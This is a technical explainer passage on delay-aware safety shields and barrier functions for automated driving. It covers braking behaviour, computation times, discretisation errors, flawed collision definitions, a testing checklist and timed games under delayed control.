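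With no observation delay, the car at the intersection braked continuously until it was out of danger. With longer delays, it braked earlier and the shield intervened for longer. The shield also switched on and off several times in the same run. It braked in case the other car had done the worst thing possible since the last observation. When newer observations showed that it had not, the shield let the reckless driver take over again, and soon had to brake once more.

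The shield also braked earlier for pedestrians as the delay increased. The published rules are enough to calculate how much earlier, if one ignores rounding and assumes that the car has to slow down before it reaches the pedestrian. From 10 m/s, the car needs seven steps of braking to reach 3 m/s, the last speed in the model above the limit of 2 m/s. In that time, it travels 22.75 metres and the pedestrian may come 7 metres closer. Since 5 metres must remain, braking has to start at a gap of at least 34.75 metres. Coasting for one more step can close the gap by up to 6 metres, 5 from the car and 1 from the pedestrian, so it is safe only from 40.75 metres. If the pedestrian stands still, each step of delay raises this minimum gap by 1 metre, as in the gap game. A shield that ignored the delay could overestimate the gap by 6 metres for each step of delay.

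Cano Córdoba and colleagues observed no violation in either scenario in any of the situations they tested, which included varying positions and speeds at the intersection. The longest delay was three steps, or 1.5 seconds. For comparison, Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, estimate that a passenger car takes about 0.5 to 1 second to respond to commands, which is one or two of these steps, not counting any delay in sensing.

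### How long the shields took to compute

Because the agent's car has three actions, each step of delay triples the number of information states. The table compares this growth with computing times on a desktop with 32 GB of memory. The time for cars without delay comes from Cano Córdoba's thesis.

| Delay d | Information states (cars) | Time, cars | Increase | Time, pedestrians | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
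| 0 | 1,147,041 | 1.5 s | | 0.8 s | |
| 1 | 3,441,123 | 13 s | 11.5 s | 9 s | 8.2 s |
| 2 | 10,323,369 | 48 s | 35 s | 34 s | 25 s |
| 3 | 30,970,107 | 167 s | 119 s | 119 s | 85 s |

The total time for cars grows by a factor of 3.7 from one step of delay to two, and by 3.5 from two to three. Both factors are above the predicted 3, but each total includes the incremental algorithm's earlier rounds for shorter delays. The increase in total time with each added step of delay is a better measure of the work in each round, and it grows by factors of 3.0 and 3.4 in both scenarios. Calculating the robustness scores may explain the remaining difference, since the number of paths to average over can grow ninefold with each step in the car scenario.

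The first step of delay raises the total much more, by a factor of almost 9 for cars and 11 for pedestrians. This is probably because the delay-free game needs only a simple backward search, while the first delayed round has to build a table for every combination of a state and a pending action.

Growth by the full number of actions also suggests that the algorithm could discard few states here. Unlike the robot and the child in their small rooms, the two cars are far from danger in most states, so nearly any short sequence of actions is still safe. If the increases in time kept growing by a factor of 3.4, a fourth step of delay would bring the total for the cars to about nine and a half minutes. That would still be practical, but a model with more variables could quickly exceed the available memory.

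### When the real car leaves the model

In the driving tests, the shield occasionally reached information states without a permitted action, which should never happen if the model is right. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to discretisation errors.

Rounding alone can cause such an error. Suppose a car starts braking from 10 m/s when it is 39.4 metres from the crossing, which the shield rounds to 40. In the next step it travels 4.75 metres, which leaves it 34.65 metres away, and the shield rounds this to 34. A model that starts from exactly 40 metres predicts 35.25 metres, which rounds to 36. If 36 is the last cell from which the car can still guarantee safety, the real car has entered a lost cell without breaking any of the shield's rules.

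The guarantee does not apply from that point on. According to Cano Córdoba, the shield's behaviour is undefined when reality departs from the model. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often the action set was empty or what the car did next. No violation followed, which is encouraging, but this may be due to safety margins elsewhere in the model or to harmless behaviour by the other road users.

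The model was meant to be cautious, so it overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking power. This is cautious for a car that has to stop before the crossing, but not for one that tries to get through before the other car arrives, because the real car may clear the crossing later than the model predicts. The model also excludes some of the other car's possible behavior. It assumes that the other car slows down by at most 1 m/s per step, but a driver who brakes hard, at 6 m/s², slows down by 3 m/s per step. A sound model would include the full range of possible responses for both cars.

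Cano Córdoba expects a sufficiently fine model to make the errors negligible. But halving the spacing of both distances and speeds raises the number of states per car from 1,071 to 4,141, which makes the game for two cars 15 times as large at every delay. A finer model that still rounds to a single successor will also still be wrong sometimes. Listing every possible successor solves the problem on any grid, though a coarse grid then gives a stricter shield.

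### What counts as a collision

Under the published definition, two cars collide when they are the same distance from the crossing. Two cars that are each 80 metres from it on perpendicular roads therefore count as colliding, although they are 113 metres apart. If one car is in the crossing and the other is 2 metres away, the definition records no collision, although two cars of ordinary length could already be touching. The distances can also swap order between two steps without being equal at either step.

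The pedestrian rule has a similar gap. At 20 m/s, the car covers 10 metres in each step. A pedestrian 6 metres ahead of the car at one step can be 4 metres behind it at the next, and neither state is unsafe under the published rule. The rule also allows contact at up to 2 m/s.

The published code may use narrower or additional conditions, but anyone building a similar shield should not copy the printed definitions. A better rule for the intersection would mark a state as unsafe if both cars could be inside the shared area of the road at any moment during the step.

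The number of runs is also missing. If engineers choose runs at random from the situations a car will meet and none ends in a violation, they can say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is at most 26% after 10 runs, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. Hand-picked dangerous situations are useful for finding errors, but they don't give such a limit. The tests show that engineers can compute delayed shields for a simple driving task within minutes and run them in a realistic simulator, but they provide much weaker evidence about how reliable the shields are.

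### A checklist for testing a delayed shield

These problems suggest a set of checks for any delayed shield:

1. Compare the model with recorded drives. For every recorded step, look up the cell, the actions and the next cell, and confirm that the model contains this transition. A missing transition is an error even if the drive ended safely. Recordings can reveal gaps but cannot prove that there are none, so the model still needs a calculation of all reachable cells.
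2. Replay the same scenarios with artificial delays from 0 to d steps. Use constant delays, varying delays and messages in the wrong order. This tests the buffer and the record of pending actions, and shows how much performance each step of delay costs.
3. Run a shield that ignores the delay in the same scenarios. If it also prevents every violation, the scenarios are too easy to show that accounting for the delay makes a difference. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report no such comparison for CARLA.
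4. Inject delays longer than d and interrupt the observations completely. The system should detect both cases and start its fallback action in time.
5. Count every empty set of permitted actions, save the information state in which it occurred, and report these cases separately from violations. Decide in advance which action the system takes.
6. Report the number of runs, how the testers chose them, and the exact definition of a violation in the code.

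Most of these checks take little effort in a simulator. A road test, like the one with F1/10 model cars on public Wi-Fi, can then show whether the measured delays and the car's responses match the model. Results from different groups are still hard to compare, and Alves Neto lists standardised benchmarks among the open challenges for reinforcement learning under delay.

### Timed games under delayed control

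Some methods avoid fixed time steps. In the timed games of *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, events can happen at any moment, and the controller schedules its actions in advance.

In the paper's example, a box on a conveyor belt passes several stations and spends 8 to 10 seconds at each. A piston must push it off the belt at the fourth station and not before. The controller can schedule a push either 13 or 22 seconds ahead. When the box arrives at the second station, it will reach the fourth after 16 to 20 seconds and leave it after 24 to 30 seconds. It is certain to be at the fourth station between 20 and 24 seconds after reaching the second, so a push scheduled 22 seconds ahead will hit it. If the box can spend as little as 6 seconds at each station, it might leave the fourth after 18 seconds or only arrive there after 20, and the controller has no winning strategy.

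The paper proves that no algorithm can solve all such games if the number of pending actions is unlimited. This is true even for safety rules and even without an opponent, because a queue of pending actions can store the memory of a general-purpose computer. With a fixed limit on pending actions, an algorithm can solve every game in at most doubly exponential time by turning it into an ordinary timed game with one extra clock per pending action. Existing tools such as UPPAAL can solve these timed games. Even with a limit of one pending action, the problem is at least exponentially hard in the worst case.

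A shield that sends one command per step and has a maximum delay meets this limit automatically. For a car, however, timed games remove only part of the discretisation. Their clocks all run at the same constant rate, so they cannot directly represent a changing speed. Engineers would still have to divide positions and speeds into cells.

### Barrier functions with delay

Control engineers often use barrier functions, which need no grid. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state x, and the state is safe if h(x) is at least 0. A filter changes the agent's command u as little as possible so that

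dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but the closer it gets, the more slowly h may fall. At the edge, h may not fall at all.

If commands take effect after a delay τ, the filter has to check this condition for the state at time t + τ. It predicts that state from the current state and the commands already sent, much as a delayed shield uses the pending actions. Molnar and colleagues prove that the system then stays safe forever if the prediction is exact and the commands sent before the filter started cause no violation during the first τ seconds.

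An automated car cannot predict exactly what other road users will do. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, an automated car followed another car with a delay of 1 second. A filter that ignored the delay failed even when the leading car drove at constant speed. A filter that predicted constant speed for the leader worked until the leader braked. The researchers then assumed that the leader could brake or accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². During the delay, its speed could differ from the prediction by up to 2.5 m/s and its position by up to 1.25 metres. With margins for these errors, the follower stayed safe but kept a slightly larger distance. With acceleration limited in this way, the maximum position error grows with the square of the delay, so a delay of 2 seconds would require a margin of 5 metres.

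An error in the assumed delay can also cause a violation. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, simulated a car with a delay of 1.2 seconds that had to keep its distance and stay within a limit on acceleration. A filter that ignored the delay broke both limits, while one that used the correct delay kept them. When the researchers set the filter for a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the car came too close, but adding a safety margin prevented this. They prove that the system remains safe if the effect of prediction errors stays below a limit set by the margin. With larger errors, the system may leave the safe set, but only by a bounded amount.

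Other versions cover different kinds of delay. *Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) treats systems whose motion depends directly on their past states. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) handles delays that the model leaves out by looking further ahead.

Barrier functions can also leave the action set empty. Avoiding a collision may require braking harder than the acceleration limit allows, so no command satisfies both conditions. Kiss, Daş and colleagues derive a test for such conflicts, which designers must apply to their own system. Designers must also find a suitable function h, and Molnar and colleagues note that proving a candidate valid is difficult when the commands have limits. For a finite game, the backward computation finds the safe states and resolves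 such conflicts automatically, provided the computer can handle the number of states.
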